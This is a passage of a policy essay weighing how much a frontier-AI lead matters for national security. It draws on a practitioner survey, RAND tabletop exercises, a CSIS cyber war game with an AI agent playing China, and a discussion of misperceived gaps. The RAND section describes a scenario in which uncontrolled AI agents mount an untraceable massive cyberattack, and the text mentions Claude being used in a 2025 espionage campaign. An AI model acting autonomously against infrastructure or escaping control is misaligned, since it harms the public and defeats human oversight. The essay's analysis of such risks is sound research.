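| National security work that could benefit most from AI | Cybersecurity and defence capabilities (78%), intelligence analysis and early warning (73%), scientific and military innovation (34%) |
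| Best military opportunities | Cyber defence and network resilience (73%), intelligence analysis and threat prediction (61%) |
| Biggest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulation (48%), coordination between government and companies (38%) |
| Main AI-driven challenges in cybersecurity (specialist section) | Attacks too fast for defenders (70%), less-skilled attackers (68%), volume of attacks (57%) |

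These percentages show how many people chose an option, but are a poor measure of how strongly they preferred it. When respondents divided 100 points between six areas of technology, they gave AI for software and cybersecurity an average of 22, compared with about 17 under an even split. Cybersecurity was still the clear favourite, but by much less than the 78% suggests.

### Useful AI and frontier AI

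Respondents ranked cybersecurity and intelligence analysis almost equally, but frontier models have a much larger measured lead in hacking than in forecasting. AI can be very useful for a task even if the newest model is not much better at it than an older one. In their written answers, most respondents valued AI in intelligence because it can read and sift far more material than people can, but an open-weight model can do much of that work.

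Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 88% expected AI to make defence significantly better, but 57% (about 24 people) thought it would tilt the balance towards attackers. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the share of all specialists who expect AI to favour attackers could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%, so the survey doesn't establish that most of them hold this view.

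Of the respondents, 52% said that using AI to find flaws and turn them into attacks was a critical risk, while only 23% said the same of new attack techniques. In written answers, they mostly expected AI to exploit existing weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. One respondent thought the most exposed targets were poorly funded operators of water and rural power systems. If so, an attacker could do a lot of damage without a frontier model, as the Artex attacks suggest. The survey didn't ask separately about breaking into well-defended military networks, which is a different problem.

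None of the published results distinguishes frontier models from merely good ones. The closest is one respondent's opinion, in a written comment, that the military that learns fastest will beat the others "even if the AI itself is slightly worse". "Slightly" could mean a lag of two months or a year. Other respondents named a shortage of staff who understand AI, incompatible data and slow purchasing as the main obstacles. As with OpenAI's interviews, these remarks about institutions are better evidence than predictions about future wars.

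Another respondent suggested that the decisive competition between the United States and China may be over which models other countries' governments and armed forces adopt as their default, rather than over who leads at the frontier. Open-weight models could do well in that competition even if they never catch up with frontier models, because their users don't depend on a foreign supplier.

A better survey could describe the same mission to two randomly chosen groups of practitioners. It would tell one group that the enemy's AI is as good as their own, tell the other that the enemy's AI is six months ahead, and ask both to estimate the chance of success. The difference between the groups' estimates would show how much practitioners think the lead affects the mission, though they could still be wrong.

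### What practitioners would and wouldn't delegate

IST also asked which kind of AI developers should give priority to:

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 28% | 10% |
| Narrow purpose | 22% | 28% |

Only one in ten chose general, highly autonomous systems. Respondents didn't object to either property by itself, since 38% chose a general system and 38% a highly autonomous one. But today's frontier models combine the two, which is largely why they can attack a whole network without help. The result doesn't mean that respondents consider such models militarily useless, since someone could oppose them because they expect them to be decisive.

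Respondents also supported limits on use that would reduce the value of a frontier model. About 67% wanted to ban autonomous cyber operations, and 70% wanted to ban AI from starting military action that could escalate a conflict between states. Almost all (96%) said only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. A force that banned autonomous cyber operations would give up part of its advantage in the task where frontier models are furthest ahead.

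The loss from requiring human approval would depend on how often a person had to give it. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign lost little time by reviewing Claude's work, but a defender that has to disconnect a machine within seconds would lose far more by waiting for approval. Commanders may also relax such rules in wartime, especially if they think the enemy has none.

### RAND's exercises

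In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants respond to a simulated crisis and RAND records what they recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparing. They usually play members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group receives intelligence reports, discusses options and advises the president, then repeats the process after new information arrives. Philanthropic donors help fund the work, but RAND says they have no influence over its findings.

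*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise that most closely resembles a race for a decisive lead, which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, players learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for direct government support.

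Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed much more about how to treat China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis with China less stable. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AGI safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

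Everyone had the same reports, so these differences came from what players believed about AGI and what they feared most. RAND didn't assign those beliefs at random, and someone already inclined to confront China may more readily believe in a first-mover advantage. The exercise shows that players who believed in a decisive lead also tended to support forceful action, but it doesn't show how much the belief caused that support.

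The scenario was about who would cross a threshold first and didn't specify a lead in months. Players had to judge whether the advantage would last, and they wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Their advice therefore can't show whether a three-month lead would matter less than a 12-month one. The scenario also involved a much larger jump in ability than the current gap between frontier and open-weight models.

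The Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times, gives better evidence about mistakes. Players faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so a government that had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong party.

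RAND has continued to run such games on other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. Running many sessions makes it easier to tell a common reaction from one peculiar to a single group, but it isn't evidence that the events in the scenarios are likely, because RAND's researchers wrote those in advance.

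### Members of Congress against an AI playing Beijing

*Red Kraken* describes a cyberattack game that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two US House committees played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. A custom AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations, played China. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent.

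The agent first attacked West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, ports and the military. It then targeted AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, to corrupt the data they used to make decisions. CSIS argues that a three-day delay can matter when troops and ammunition have to reach a port in time. If so, a capability that a rival could neutralise within a week might still be worth having at the start of a war.

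The agent's success is weak evidence of whether a better model would give China an advantage, because the rules favoured the side that moved second. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets. An attacker that can see this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win five. If the defender protects only five targets, the attacker can take the other five with only 15 tokens. A very simple program could find these moves. To measure the value of better AI, CSIS would have to replay the game with a stronger and a weaker agent under the same rules.

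The record of real attacks is another reason for caution. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations because three limits have largely confined them to tactical uses. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, but not equally. A game that starts by assuming a successful attack on ports does not test how far AI has removed those limits.

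### How a mistaken belief can cause a real crisis

Governments act on how far ahead or behind a rival they think they are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base their survey on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 argument that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from the situation itself. In the late 1950s, for example, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the belief in a "missile gap" helped drive a large American build-up.

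A simple calculation shows how such a mistake can happen even if leaders reason carefully. Suppose a rival's decisive lead in AI would cost a country 100 units of harm, and sabotaging the rival's programme now would cost 20 and certainly prevent it. Acting looks worthwhile if leaders put the chance of a decisive lead above 20%. The real chance doesn't affect their choice, but it does affect the result:

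| Real chance of a decisive lead | Chance leaders believe | Decision | Expected harm | Expected harm if they knew the real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | Act | 20 | 2 |
| 30% | 2% | Wait | 30 | 20 |

In the first row, a false alarm makes the expected harm ten times as large. In the second, complacency makes it one and a half times as large. The example leaves out retaliation, which would make a false alarm worse. The rival may also be unprepared for an attack if it knows its own AI isn't decisive but doesn't realise that others think it is.

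A leading country can also benefit when a rival believes in its lead. A rival that wrongly thinks the leader can disable its networks may back down without a fight. But the leader can't rely on this, because the same belief might instead provoke the early strike that Pruet and colleagues describe.

American practitioners already worry about such a gap. Respondents gave the risk that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority the third-highest score among the risks of military AI. Asked about China, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models suggests that such beliefs, right or wrong, already affect policy.

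Leaders would also find it hard to check their beliefs during a crisis. Several survey respondents said the US government can't test frontier models independently and relies too much on what companies tell it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that governments in RAND's exercises likewise depended on whatever the developer chose to share. A company asking for government support, like the one in the Two Moonshots scenario, has a reason to exaggerate its lead.

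Exercises can strengthen a mistaken belief. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises news coverage of AI companies' internal rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack for treating the scenario, and serious people's worry about it, as evidence of the threat. Officials who have spent two hours responding to a simulated Chinese breakthrough could make the same error. A trustworthy test of the rival's model would be better evidence. In the first row of the table, a test result that lowered the leaders' estimate from 30% to 10% would be enough to stop them from acting.
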